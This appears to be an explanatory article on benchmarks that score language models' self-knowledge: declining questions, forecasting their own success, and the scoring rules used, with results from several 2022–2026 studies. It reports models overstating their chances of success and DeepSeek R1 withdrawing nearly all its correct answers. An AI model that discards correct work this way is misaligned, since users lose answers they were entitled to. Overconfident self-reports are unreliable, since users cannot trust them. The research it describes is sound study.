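# Benchmarks that measure whether language models know when to decline, how to break a task down and whether they will succeed

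## What do these benchmarks measure that counting solved tasks does not?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers use benchmarks to compare language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and similar products. The usual score is task success, the share of tasks on which the model's answer or finished work passes the task's check. A smaller group of benchmarks scores how a model handles its own limits, such as by declining a question it would probably get wrong, splitting up a task that is too large for it, or estimating in advance how likely it is to succeed.

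Suppose two agents (language models that carry out tasks for a user) are given the same 100 tasks and each solves 40. The first answers every task, so its user receives 60 wrong answers. The second declines 50 of the tasks it cannot solve and gets the other ten wrong. Both have a task success rate of 40%, but 80% of the second agent's answers are right, compared with 40% of the first's. The second agent's user also knows which 50 tasks to take elsewhere. If a right answer is worth a dollar and a wrong one costs a dollar, the first agent loses its user $20 and the second earns its user $30.

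Declining is useful only if the agent declines the right tasks. A third agent of the same ability that declined 50 tasks at random would discard about 20 right answers and 30 wrong ones. The answers it submitted would also include about 20 right and 30 wrong, so they would be no more reliable than those of the agent that never declines.

*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) measured this selectivity in 20 models. After each answer, the model had to either keep it or withdraw it. Its score was the percentage of wrong answers it withdrew minus the percentage of right answers it withdrew. (The second agent above would score 83 percentage points and the other two about zero.) Ranking the models by this score roughly reversed their ranking by task success. GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, came first on task success but ninth on selectivity. Anthropic's small model Claude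 Haiku 4.5 was second on selectivity, despite coming thirteenth on task success.

The reversal is suggestive, but it comes from a single-author preprint with one run per model, and some of the numbers behind it are fragile. The most selective model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 39 points over five groups of tasks, but its average would be 26 without the one group where it scored 93. Sonnet solved 97.7% of the 88 tasks in that group, which leaves two wrong answers, and the score of 93 depends on its having withdrawn both.

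Counting solved tasks also fails to distinguish models when they solve nearly all the tasks or none of them. A benchmark is saturated when models score so close to its maximum that the scores no longer tell them apart. If five models each solve between 97 and 99 tasks out of 100, the differences may well be due to chance. Tasks that no model can solve give every model the same score of zero. A score for self-judgement might still separate such models, and Masson and Hill claim in *Capability-Controlled Metacognition* that their benchmark, Meta-HCH-Bench, does so even when no model solves any task.

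### Monitoring and control

The term for these abilities, metacognition, comes from psychology and means a system's judgement of its own thinking and its use of that judgement. Here it describes only how language models behave and does not imply that they experience anything.

Much of the later work on AI borrows an account of human memory that Nelson and Narens (1990) set out in *Metamemory*. They divided thinking into an object level, which does the work (memorising a list of words, say), and a meta level, which keeps a running model of that work and directs it. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta level. Control is the flow in the other direction, which the meta level uses to start, continue or end an action.

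Control needs monitoring to respond to how the work is going, because control alone provides no information, just as speaking into a telephone doesn't tell the speaker what is happening at the other end. The two are still logically independent, so a system can have either one without the other. Nelson and Narens compare monitoring without control to a spy, or to a time traveller who can watch history but not affect it. Control without monitoring has no feedback, so it would keep issuing the same orders whatever happened at the level it controls.

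They cite an experiment in which control depended on poor monitoring. Nelson and a colleague told college students to study each item until they were sure they would get it right on the coming test. The students then recalled 49% of the items. On this account, the rule for stopping was sensible but the students misjudged when they had met it, which the test score alone could not show.

The three behaviours that the benchmarks score fit into this scheme, though not perfectly:

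- A self-forecast is a model's stated probability that it will succeed, or its estimate of the quality or cost of its own work. This is monitoring.
- Abstention is declining to give a definite answer, either because the question has none or because the model would probably get it wrong. This is mostly control, since the model ends an action or never starts it.
- Task decomposition is breaking a task into subtasks whose results combine into a solution of the whole. This too is mostly control.

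A model can decline a question or break down a task without assessing its own abilities. If it declines a question that has no answer, it may have judged only the question. Almost any planner, however able, would divide building a website into a database and a set of pages. A split reflects self-knowledge when it depends on what the particular model can do in one go. A weak model should split the work into smaller parts than a strong one, and neither should split the parts it can already do.

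One reason to measure both monitoring and control, even though one is supposed to feed the other, is that a model's forecast may have no effect on what it does next. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by zxsimon, compares the problem to one in economics, where consumers' purchases are better evidence of what they want than their survey answers. If a model is offered a bet on its own answer, with suitable payoffs, its choice to bet or pass implies a level of confidence. The inference holds only if the model is rational, indifferent to risk and trying to maximise its expected winnings. Those are large assumptions about a language model, which may pass up a good bet because of caution rather than low confidence.

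Choices alone have the opposite weakness. Five of the 20 models in Cacioli's battery kept nearly all their answers, right or wrong. A record of kept and withdrawn answers cannot show whether these models had no signal about their errors or had some signal and did not use it. Cacioli reads the pattern as consistent with the second explanation, monitoring without control, but it is equally consistent with the first. DeepSeek R1 went to the other extreme, withdrawing between 91% and 99% of its answers in each of five groups of tasks, although every answer was right in four of those groups. Anyone who looked only at the errors it withdrew would think it an excellent judge of its own work.

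These benchmarks also test how far a model's stated probabilities can be trusted. Nelson and Narens proposed treating people's reports on their own minds as behaviour to compare with an objective result, such as a later test. An astronomer may take what a telescope shows as a true picture of the sky, but someone who studies telescopes points one at a known object and records where the image is accurate and where it is distorted. Nelson and Narens wanted introspective reports to be studied in this second way. A benchmark for self-forecasts likewise compares a model's "90% sure" with its actual results, which requires no theory of how the model arrived at the number.

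### Judgements before, during and after a task

Nelson and Narens distinguish prospective judgements, about future performance, from retrospective ones, such as confidence in an answer already given. They describe three prospective judgements: a guess before study about how hard an item will be to learn, a judgement during or after study about whether one will recall it later, and the feeling of knowing something one cannot currently recall. They report that these three do not correlate highly with one another, so a test of one is a poor substitute for a test of the others, at least in people.

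For a language model at work on a task, the stages look like this:

| Stage | Monitoring | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Before | How likely is success, and at what cost? | Attempt, decline, delegate or split the task |
| During | Is this approach working? Would more time help? | Continue, change approach or stop |
| After | Is the finished answer right? | Hand it in, withdraw it or redo it |

The earliest judgement has the least to go on, because there is no work yet to inspect. It also matters most when failure is costly. Take a task worth $10 to the user if it succeeds, where the attempt costs $2 in computing and a failure does $30 of damage. With a probability of success *p*, the expected gain from trying is

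10*p* − 30(1 − *p*) − 2,

which is positive only when *p* is above 0.8. If failure did no damage, the threshold would fall to 0.2, and a rough guess would usually be good enough. With the damage included, an agent that puts its chances at 0.9 when they are really 0.5 goes ahead and loses $12 per task on average.

A good judgement after the attempt can make up for a bad one beforehand if the harm comes from someone relying on the answer, as with a wrong diagnosis. An agent that recognises its failures perfectly can withhold those answers, which turns the average loss of $12 into a gain of $3. But if the attempt itself does the harm, as when an agent deletes the wrong files, the later judgement comes too late. Deciding to delegate the task to a better model or a person is also most useful before the first attempt has used up the time and money.

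Cacioli tested whether models that judge their answers well afterwards also choose well beforehand. In a further set of 72 items, the model first chose between answering directly (full credit if right, nothing if wrong), asking for a hint (half credit) and declining (a quarter credit). Across the 20 models, the share of items answered directly correlated at only 0.17 with how selectively the models withdrew answers. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.29 to 0.57, and he acknowledges that the correlation alone is weak evidence. He puts more weight on individual cases such as Sonnet, which was the most selective model after answering but answered 98.6% of these items directly. He concludes that Sonnet monitors its answers without regulating its choices.

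That conclusion seems too strong. Sonnet's score on the 72 items corresponds to about 65 right answers from 71 direct attempts. Under these payoffs, a model that is right nine times in ten should answer nearly everything directly. If Sonnet had predicted perfectly which six items it would get wrong, it could have asked for hints on those and gained at most three points out of 72. The two kinds of judgement may well be separate abilities in language models, as they are in people, but testing this requires items that the model fails much more often.

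### From calibration studies to a contest

Research on language models took up monitoring first. Studies of calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, drew attention in 2022, when Kadavath and colleagues showed, in Cacioli's summary, that models can tell questions they answer correctly from those they do not. Benchmarks of abstention followed in 2025, among them AbstentionBench, which tests whether models decline questions they should not answer. Control more broadly received less attention. In *Toward Artificial Metacognition*, an overview of AI research on the subject, Shakarian (2026) found that the largest advances had been in detecting errors and that very little work had addressed how a system should allocate its own resources. He also called for more datasets and benchmarks.

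Google DeepMind addressed this gap in March 2026 as part of a broader proposal for comparing AI systems with people across the whole range of human cognition. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (artificial general intelligence), by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), lists ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. Evaluators would give the same unpublished tasks for each faculty to the system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then report the percentage of people the system outperforms.

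Burnell and colleagues divide metacognition into knowledge of one's own abilities and limits, monitoring, and control. Their scheme describes what a system can accomplish and leaves open how it does so. It does not group the three behaviours covered here together. Self-forecasts fall under monitoring, where "confidence calibration" includes estimates of whether an action will succeed. Control includes correcting errors and choosing learning strategies, but has no separate entry for declining a task. Breaking a problem into sub-goals appears under problem solving, and planning under executive functions. On this classification, a benchmark that rewards good decomposition therefore at least partly tests something other than metacognition. Its designers have to show that the quality of a split reflects what the model knows about itself, which a high planning score does not establish.

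They also judged that existing benchmarks left large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), the announcement that accompanied the framework, invited outsiders to fill these gaps, and a fifth in executive functions, through a contest on Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions. Entrants had from 17 March to 16 April to design and run a benchmark. The prizes totalled $200,000, with $10,000 for each of the top two entries in each of the five tracks and $25,000 for each of the four best entries overall.

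The winners of the metacognition track are hard to establish. nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an opinion piece and weak evidence, reports that the results came out on 1 June and that one of the four grand prizes went to GAUGE, a benchmark from Eros GenAI that tests whether models recognise their own uncertainty. GAUGE sounds like a metacognition entry, but the piece doesn't give its track or name the metacognition winners. zxsimon's team entered benchmarks for both metacognition and executive functions, and won a track prize for executive functions. Meta-HCH-Bench was also in the metacognition track. Masson and Hill mention no prize in their description of it, and its results carry the weight of a contest entry.

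## How is a model's forecast of its own success scored?

Three hypothetical language models attempt the same ten tasks and solve the same four. Before starting, each model assigns every task a probability of success. Model A assigns 0.4 to every task. Model B assigns 0.8 to five tasks, of which it solves four, and 0.1 to the other five, of which it solves none. Model C divides the tasks into the same two groups but assigns 0.95 to the first and 0.7 to the second. All three have a base rate (the share of tasks solved) of 0.4.

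B's forecasts are clearly the most useful of the three. The common scoring methods differ on whether A or C comes second, and one ranks A above B.

### The Brier score

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the best-known score in 1950, for weather forecasts. It is the mean squared difference between forecasts and outcomes:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (*p* − *y*)²

Here *N* is the number of tasks, *p* is the model's forecast for a task, and *y* is 1 if the model solves it and 0 if it fails. A lower score is better. A model that forecasts 0.5 for every task scores 0.25, whether or not it solves them.

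B's four successes at 0.8 add 0.04 each to the sum, its one failure at 0.8 adds 0.64, and its five failures at 0.1 add 0.01 each. The total is 0.85, so B's Brier score is 0.085. A scores 0.24 and C about 0.336. Most of C's score comes from its forecasts of 0.7 on five tasks that it failed.

The reason for squaring the differences is that it makes honesty the best policy. Suppose a model's real chance of solving a task is *q* and it says *p*. Its expected loss is

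*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term doesn't depend on the model's forecast, and the term before it is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so the average penalty is lowest when the forecast equals the real chance of success. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. The absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not a proper rule, because it can reward exaggeration. If the real chance is 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 gets an average penalty of 0.42 under that rule, while a forecast of 1 gets only 0.30. Under the Brier score, the same two forecasts get 0.21 and 0.30.

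A developer who trains a model to lower its Brier score is not training it to exaggerate, because the Brier score is a proper rule. But a proper rule doesn't by itself make a model honest, since the model may not be optimising for the score.

Raw Brier scores are hard to compare between models that solve different numbers of tasks. A model that always states its base rate *b* scores *b*(1 − *b*). That is 0.24 for a model that solves 40% of its tasks and 0.16 for one that solves 80%, although neither forecast gives any hint of which tasks will succeed. The skill score corrects for this by measuring improvement over a reference forecast:

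Skill = 1 − (Brier score / Brier score of the reference)

With the base rate as the reference, A has a skill of 0, B about 0.65 and C about −0.40. The reference has an unfair advantage, because nobody knows the base rate until the model has finished the tasks. A slightly negative skill score is therefore less damning than it sounds. (Dividing by *b*(1 − *b*) also makes the skill score unstable when the base rate is close to 0 or 1.)

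In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) scored forecasts by agents built on 15 models. They subtracted the Brier score from 1, without comparing it with that of a reference forecast. The resulting score depends on raw accuracy, although they describe their metrics as independent of it. A model that always forecasts its overall success rate would score 0.76 if it solved 40% of its tasks and 0.84 if it solved 80%.

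### Level and ranking

C's trouble is that its numbers are too high. It is as good as B at telling the tasks apart. In 1973 Allan Murphy, also a meteorologist, showed how to separate these two things. Put all tasks with the same forecast into one group. If group *k* has *n*ₖ tasks, a forecast of *p*ₖ and a solved share of *o*ₖ, then

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*)(*p*ₖ − *o*ₖ)². This is the gap between what the model said and what happened, so, despite the name, lower is better.
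- Resolution = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*)(*o*ₖ − *b*)². This measures how far the groups' success rates differ from the overall rate, and higher is better.
- Uncertainty = *b*(1 − *b*). This depends only on the base rate.

For B, the group forecast at 0.8 has a success rate of 0.8, and the group forecast at 0.1 has a success rate of 0. The gaps of 0 and 0.1 give a reliability of 0.005. Both success rates are 0.4 from the base rate, so the resolution is 0.16. The sum is 0.005 − 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.085, as before.

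| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.085 | 0.336 |
| Skill score | 0 | 0.65 | −0.40 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0.005 | 0.256 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Uncertainty | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.05 | 0.425 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Someone who had seen enough of C's past results could correct its forecasts by reading 0.95 as 0.8 and 0.7 as nearly zero. Converting A's forecasts this way wouldn't help, because A gives every task the same forecast.

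But C's sorting may be worth nothing until someone makes the repair. Suppose, as before, that a success earns $10 and an attempt costs $2, and that failure does no damage. The threshold for attempting a task is then a 0.2 chance of success. B would attempt only its five promising tasks and earn $30. C would attempt all ten and earn $20, the same as A.

Calibration error looks only at the level of the forecasts. The evaluator divides the range from 0 to 1 into bins, compares the average forecast in each bin with the share of tasks solved, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of tasks in each bin:

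Calibration error = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*) |*p*ₖ − *o*ₖ|

where *p*ₖ is now the average forecast in bin *k*. This is the measure that puts A, with a perfect zero, ahead of B. Calibration error is therefore a poor guide to usefulness when it appears alone.

AUROC looks only at ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen solved task got a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting half:

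AUROC = (wins + ½ ties) / (number of solved–failed pairs)

Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. The example has 4 × 6 = 24 pairs. B gives the solved task a higher forecast in 20 of them and the same forecast in the other four, so its AUROC is 22/24, or about 0.92. C has the same AUROC, because raising all the forecasts without changing their order doesn't change any of the comparisons.

The formula that Rabanser and colleagues print gives no credit for ties. Under it, B and C would score 0.83 and A would score 0, the same as if A had ranked every pair backwards.

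### Dividing out ability at the task

A less obvious problem with AUROC is that it tends to rise when the task gets easier for the model. To see why, suppose a model has to label sentences as positive or negative. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, assumes that each sentence gives the model evidence that varies along a single scale. The evidence from positive sentences forms a bell curve, and the evidence from negative sentences forms an overlapping one centred lower on the scale. The model answers "positive" when the evidence is above a cut-off.

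The distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations, is called *d*′ ("d-prime"). It measures ability at the task:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*H* is the share of positive sentences that the model labels positive, *F* is the share of negative sentences that it labels positive, and *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If *H* is 84% and *F* is 16%, *d*′ is about 2.

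An ideal observer is most confident when the evidence is far from the cut-off. When the curves are far apart, the task is easier, and nearly all the observer's errors come from evidence close to the cut-off, where its confidence is low. Its confidence therefore separates right answers from wrong ones better on an easy task than on a hard one, even though it uses the evidence equally well on both.

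Meta-*d*′ is the *d*′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the model's confidence ratings. Dividing it by the model's actual *d*′ gives the M-ratio. If *d*′ is 2 and meta-*d*′ is 1.5, the M-ratio is 0.75, which means that the model's confidence reflects only part of the information behind its answers. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) explains that an M-ratio above 1 means that confidence reflects information that did not drive the answer.

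Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, estimated AUROC and M-ratio for GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. In three separate tasks, the models classified sentences as positive or negative, spoken or written, and intact or missing a "the". M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90. Across the nine combinations of model and task, AUROC had a rank correlation of 0.9 with *d*′, so it largely reflected how easy the task was. GPT-5's AUROC differed significantly between tasks, but its M-ratio did not.

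They also found that Mistral on the spoken-or-written task had a higher M-ratio but a lower AUROC than DeepSeek on the positive-or-negative task. They chose this pair to illustrate the problem, and the two results differ in both model and task. When they compared models on the same task, AUROC and the M-ratio broadly agreed. AUROC therefore seems more likely to mislead in comparisons between benchmarks than in rankings of models on one benchmark, at least if the models have similar ability.

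The M-ratio doesn't fully remove the effect of difficulty either. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tested 17 measures on human data. Going from hard to easy conditions raised AUROC by about 2.3 standard deviations and lowered the M-ratio by 0.18. The difference between meta-*d*′ and *d*′, an alternative to their ratio, fell by 0.58. *Measuring metacognitive performance* also found this difference heavily biased, in both simulations and human data.

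M-ratios are also noisy. When Rahnev compared the same people's M-ratios on different days, the agreement was 0.16 with 50 trials and 0.42 with 400, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Some of the disagreement may come from changes in the people, whereas a fixed language model wouldn't change. The agreement between two halves of the same data is therefore a fairer guide for models. It was above 0.83 for every measure with 100 trials but averaged only 0.42 with 50. Servajean and Servajean used at least 10,000 sentences for each estimate, far more than most benchmarks of difficult tasks could supply.

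The largest obstacle is that the theory behind the M-ratio assumes a choice between two options, but people mostly ask language models for written answers, code or finished jobs. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, first reported M-ratios for four small open models answering trivia questions, then withdrew them for this reason. Without two options, the only distinction left is between right and wrong answers, so both *d*′ and meta-*d*′ come from the same table of confidence against correctness. Their ratio then stays near 1 however well the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, calculate *d*′ this way, so their M-ratios of 0.62 to 0.92 for six models are hard to interpret.

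Cacioli's replacement is the share of the uncertainty about correctness that disappears once one knows the model's confidence:

(information that confidence gives about correctness) / (total uncertainty about correctness)

Both quantities are in bits. In the ten-task example, the total uncertainty is 0.97 bits. After hearing B's forecasts, an observer still has 0.72 bits of uncertainty about each task forecast at 0.8 and none about the others, an average of 0.36 bits. B therefore scores (0.97 − 0.36)/0.97, or about 0.63. C scores the same and A scores 0. This measure works for any kind of task, but a model that ranked its tasks exactly backwards would also score 0.63, because its forecasts would be just as informative to anyone who knew to reverse them. It ranked Cacioli's four models in the same order as AUROC did, so there is little evidence yet that it adds anything in practice.

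In *Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) used only two-choice questions and compared a model's actual ability with the ability an ideal observer would need to give the same confidence ratings. Their measure varied far less in their experiments than AUROC, calibration error or the Brier score, and they take this stability as evidence that it separates self-knowledge from task ability. The evidence is weak, because a measure that gave every model the same score would vary even less.

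### Choices that change the result

**Bins.** Suppose a fourth model, D, forecasts 0.3 on five tasks, of which it solves four, and 0.5 on five others, all of which it fails. Its ranking is almost perfectly backwards. With two bins, one for forecasts up to 0.5 and one for those above, all its forecasts fall into the first. The average forecast and the share of tasks solved are both 0.4, so the calibration error is zero. With five bins of equal width, the two forecasts fall into different bins and the error is 0.5. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) notes the general problem that binning can hide opposite errors within a bin.

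The effect also appears in real forecasts. On one set of multiple-choice questions, Dai and Wang found that the calibration error of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 0.082 with 10 bins to 0.102 with 20. (That is a rise of 24%, although their text puts the variation at about 13%.) Replacing the 10 bins of equal width with 10 that held equal numbers of questions lowered GPT-5.2's error from 0.082 to 0.051 and that of Meta's LLaMA-4 Maverick from 0.115 to 0.078. A reader who compared Maverick's 0.078 in one paper with GPT-5.2's 0.082 in another could wrongly conclude that Maverick was better calibrated.

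Several methods are meant to spare the evaluator the choice of bins. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses a procedure that adds bins as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. *V-ECE* (2026) replaces the bins with a fitted model of how often each forecast comes true. The Brier score needs no bins unless the evaluator splits it into Murphy's parts.

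Calibration error also tends to come out too high when it is measured on few tasks. A forecaster who says 0.5 before each of ten fair coin tosses is perfectly calibrated, but the share of heads will usually differ from a half, so the measured error will average 0.12. With 1,000 tosses it would average about 0.01. Adding bins makes the bias worse because each bin then holds fewer tasks. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) cites a proposal to let the number of bins grow with the cube root of the number of tasks, so eight times as many tasks would get twice as many bins.

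Small samples affect other scores too. If B had happened to solve one of its five unpromising tasks, its AUROC would have fallen from 0.92 to 0.80 and its skill score from 0.65 to 0.34.

A language model may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. A single attempt at each of ten tasks cannot distinguish a model that can always do four of them and never the other six from a model that has a 40% chance on each and happened to solve four. Both results give a base rate of 0.4. A's constant forecast of 0.4 is the best possible for the second model, but for the first it does not separate the tasks the model can solve from those it can't.

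Repeated attempts let an evaluator compare each forecast with the model's success rate on that task. If a model forecasts a 0.7 chance of success and succeeds in seven runs out of ten, its forecast matches its success rate. Scoring that forecast against a single run would add 0.09 to the Brier score's sum of squared errors if the run succeeded and 0.49 if it failed. Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times to measure how consistent agents are, but their formula for the Brier score compares each forecast with a single success or failure. Repeated runs also let an evaluator calculate AUROC within a single task. They don't replace a larger set of tasks, since ten runs of each of ten tasks still cover only ten tasks.

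The simplest way to get a forecast is to ask the model how likely it is to succeed. Another is to calculate one from the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens (words or parts of words) in its answer as it writes. Cacioli used the average logarithm of these probabilities as the model's confidence. This gives a finely graded number, but he acknowledges that it partly measures how fluent the answer is. Some companies don't disclose these probabilities, and the method can't produce a forecast before the model has attempted an answer.

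Models' stated probabilities are coarse. Dai and Wang asked six models for confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 and found that the three numbers each model used most made up 78% to 92% of its responses. When they raised the bottom of the scale to 60 and told the models that 60 meant no confidence, the responses still clustered near the top of the scale. A stated "90" therefore seems to reflect a tendency to reuse certain numbers as well as the model's judgement.

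Clustered confidence scores create many ties, which limits AUROC. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68% of the questions and was right on 79% of those, barely above its 78% overall. With these figures, its AUROC cannot be above about 0.57 if ties count half, yet Dai and Wang report 0.79. Either they counted ties differently or some of their numbers are wrong. Their recommendation to use a scale from 0 to 20 rests largely on the doubtful M-ratios and needs independent confirmation.

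Servajean and Servajean point out that the two kinds of probability need not agree. Both also depend on how developers train the model. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), stated confidence is mostly too high, and training on human feedback worsened the calibration of the probabilities in GPT-4's output.

All of these scores depend on the evaluator correctly judging which tasks the model solved. Cacioli's automatic checker often failed to recognise a right answer inside a longer sentence. It missed 53% of the answers that humans judged right for one model and 26% for another. After he corrected the checker, the measured accuracy of Mistral's model rose from 43% to 56%, and the model fell from first to third of four in how informative its confidence was. He had earlier reported that less accurate models had more informative confidence, but he withdrew that finding as largely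 a product of the faulty checker. The corrected checker still rejects some right answers, more often for some models than for others.

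## How well do models predict whether they will succeed?

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), an early and widely cited paper, tested Anthropic models with between 0.8 and 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). When the options in a multiple-choice question were labelled with letters, the probabilities that the largest models gave to the letters closely matched how often those options were right. This match, called calibration, improved with model size and when the prompt included a few worked examples. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration much worse, because the models tended not to choose it.

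Most questions don't come with answer options, so Kadavath and colleagues also tried a measure they called P(True). The model wrote an answer, then saw the question again with that answer and labeled it (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model gave to (A). Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 examples, it was fairly well calibrated, and answers with a P(True) above 50% were right much more often than the model's answers overall.

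P(True) is the model's judgement of a finished answer. To get a forecast before the model answers, the researchers used P(IK), the probability that "I know". They sampled 30 answers to each of a large set of trivia questions, then gave the model an extra output and trained it to predict the share that were correct from the question alone. On new trivia questions, the 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.86. On arithmetic, which this training hadn't covered, the AUROC was higher at 0.93, but the Brier score was worse (0.19 against 0.15). The model could rank the arithmetic problems by how likely it was to solve them, but its forecasts were at the wrong overall level. When it had to supply the missing last word of a passage, its forecasts were low throughout and its Brier score was 0.43, much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always forecasting 50%. Training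 on these other tasks largely fixed both problems.

These results don't carry over directly to current models. Kadavath and colleagues worked mainly with models trained only to predict text. The few they tested after training on human feedback looked badly calibrated, although a single adjustment that flattened all their probabilities mostly fixed this. Models also needed special training to estimate P(IK), while later studies just ask for a percentage. Answering a trivia question is also a much shorter task than repairing a program.

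### Coding tasks with a price on failure

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate their chance of success, as a percentage, before, during and after coding work. In the first experiment, models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated their chance of solving each of the 1,140 short Python tasks in the BigCodeBench benchmark in one attempt, and attempted the tasks in a separate run. The researchers warned them in the prompt that a failure after a confident forecast would be a very serious mistake. They also switched off the models' hidden reasoning, so that a model couldn't solve the whole task before forecasting the result.

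Every model predicted more successes than it achieved, but most did better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail. Among the Claude models, those with greater general ability were less overconfident and had higher AUROCs, though most of them still had lower AUROCs than several Llama and GPT models. The Llama and GPT families showed no such trend.

The next experiment tied earnings to the forecasts. A model was offered nine contracts in a row, each for one BigCodeBench task, and could accept or decline each one. A correct solution earned $1 and a wrong one cost $1. The model learned the outcome after each accepted contract and could see the whole history. It could solve the tasks in half the contracts, so accepting all of them would earn nothing on average, while accepting only the solvable ones would earn an average of $0.50 per contract offered.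 Each model went through 512 such sequences.

GPT-4.1 hardly changed its forecasts or decisions, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective, and by the fifth contract it was accepting about half, which is the right share. Its profits rose although its AUROC did not. Other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more by the ninth contract than on the first. Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. All the models kept predicting success more than half the time, although they had failed half the time.

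Barkan and colleagues attribute the higher profits mainly to declining more contracts. Declining more would not be enough by itself, because declining at random would leave the expected profit at zero. Sonnet seems to have had some ability from the start to distinguish tasks it would complete from tasks it would fail, but this had little effect on its profits until it began to decline contracts.

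They also asked whether the decisions were rational given the stated probabilities, and concluded that they approximately were. On this view, the models chose sensibly but on the basis of inflated numbers. There were two tests. For each level of profit so far, they looked for a threshold such that the model accepted contracts with forecasts above it and declined the rest. Nearly all decisions fitted. They then worked out how much the model must value each level of profit, *w*, given that it is indifferent at the threshold probability *p*:

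*p* · *u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(*w* − 1) = *u*(*w*)

The resulting values *u* always rose with profit, as they should for a model that wants to earn more. But this test can't fail. Rearranging the equation gives

*u*(*w* + 1) − *u*(*w*) = [(1 − *p*)/*p*] · [*u*(*w*) − *u*(*w* − 1)]

so if one extra dollar has a positive value, every other one does too, whatever the threshold between 0 and 1.

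The evidence for rationality therefore depends on how well thresholds fit the models' decisions, and it is weaker for some models than for others. A model that accepted 95% of contracts would fit a very low threshold at least 95% of the time, even if its forecasts did not affect its choices. The fit is stronger evidence for a model like Sonnet 3.5, which declined half. But the model gave its forecast and then its decision in one line of text, so it may have written a decision to match the number it had just produced.

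The thresholds were above 50%, which Barkan and colleagues interpret as risk aversion. But a model would also behave this way if it had learned to correct for its overconfidence, or if it was following the prompt, which told it to decline any contract it wasn't confident about. The researchers note that an agent that can foresee its own failures is safer to rely on but also more useful to someone who wants to misuse it.

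### Forecasts during a longer task

Barkan and colleagues tested whether models' forecasts of their own success improve once they have begun to work. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects. The agent edits the project's code, and tests check whether the problem is fixed. Ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic could each make up to 70 tool calls (commands run on a computer) per problem, and gave a new forecast after each call.

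All ten models were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more so as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became substantially less overconfident. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose over the early steps because they quickly became confident on problems they went on to solve. It then fell below where it had started as their confidence on the other problems slowly caught up. Most OpenAI models got better at telling successes from failures step by step, but only four of the ten were significantly better at it after finishing than after the first step. Models that reasoned before replying were no better than those that didn't.

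Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied harder repairs in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, using 100 random problems from SWE-bench Pro, where a typical solution changes about 107 lines across four files. A separate agent built on the same model as the repair agent made the forecasts, so these are self-forecasts only in a loose sense. Before the repair, the forecaster could read the project's code but not run it. Afterwards, it saw the finished change and estimated whether it was correct. In a variant of this review, the researchers prompted it to look for bugs first.

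| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast before | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average forecast after | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average forecast after looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Brier score before | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.34 |
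| Brier score after | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Brier score after looking for bugs | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.26 |

All nine Brier scores are worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would score. GPT's forecasts averaged 73% after repairs that succeeded 35% of the time, and Gemini's averaged 77% after repairs that succeeded 22% of the time.

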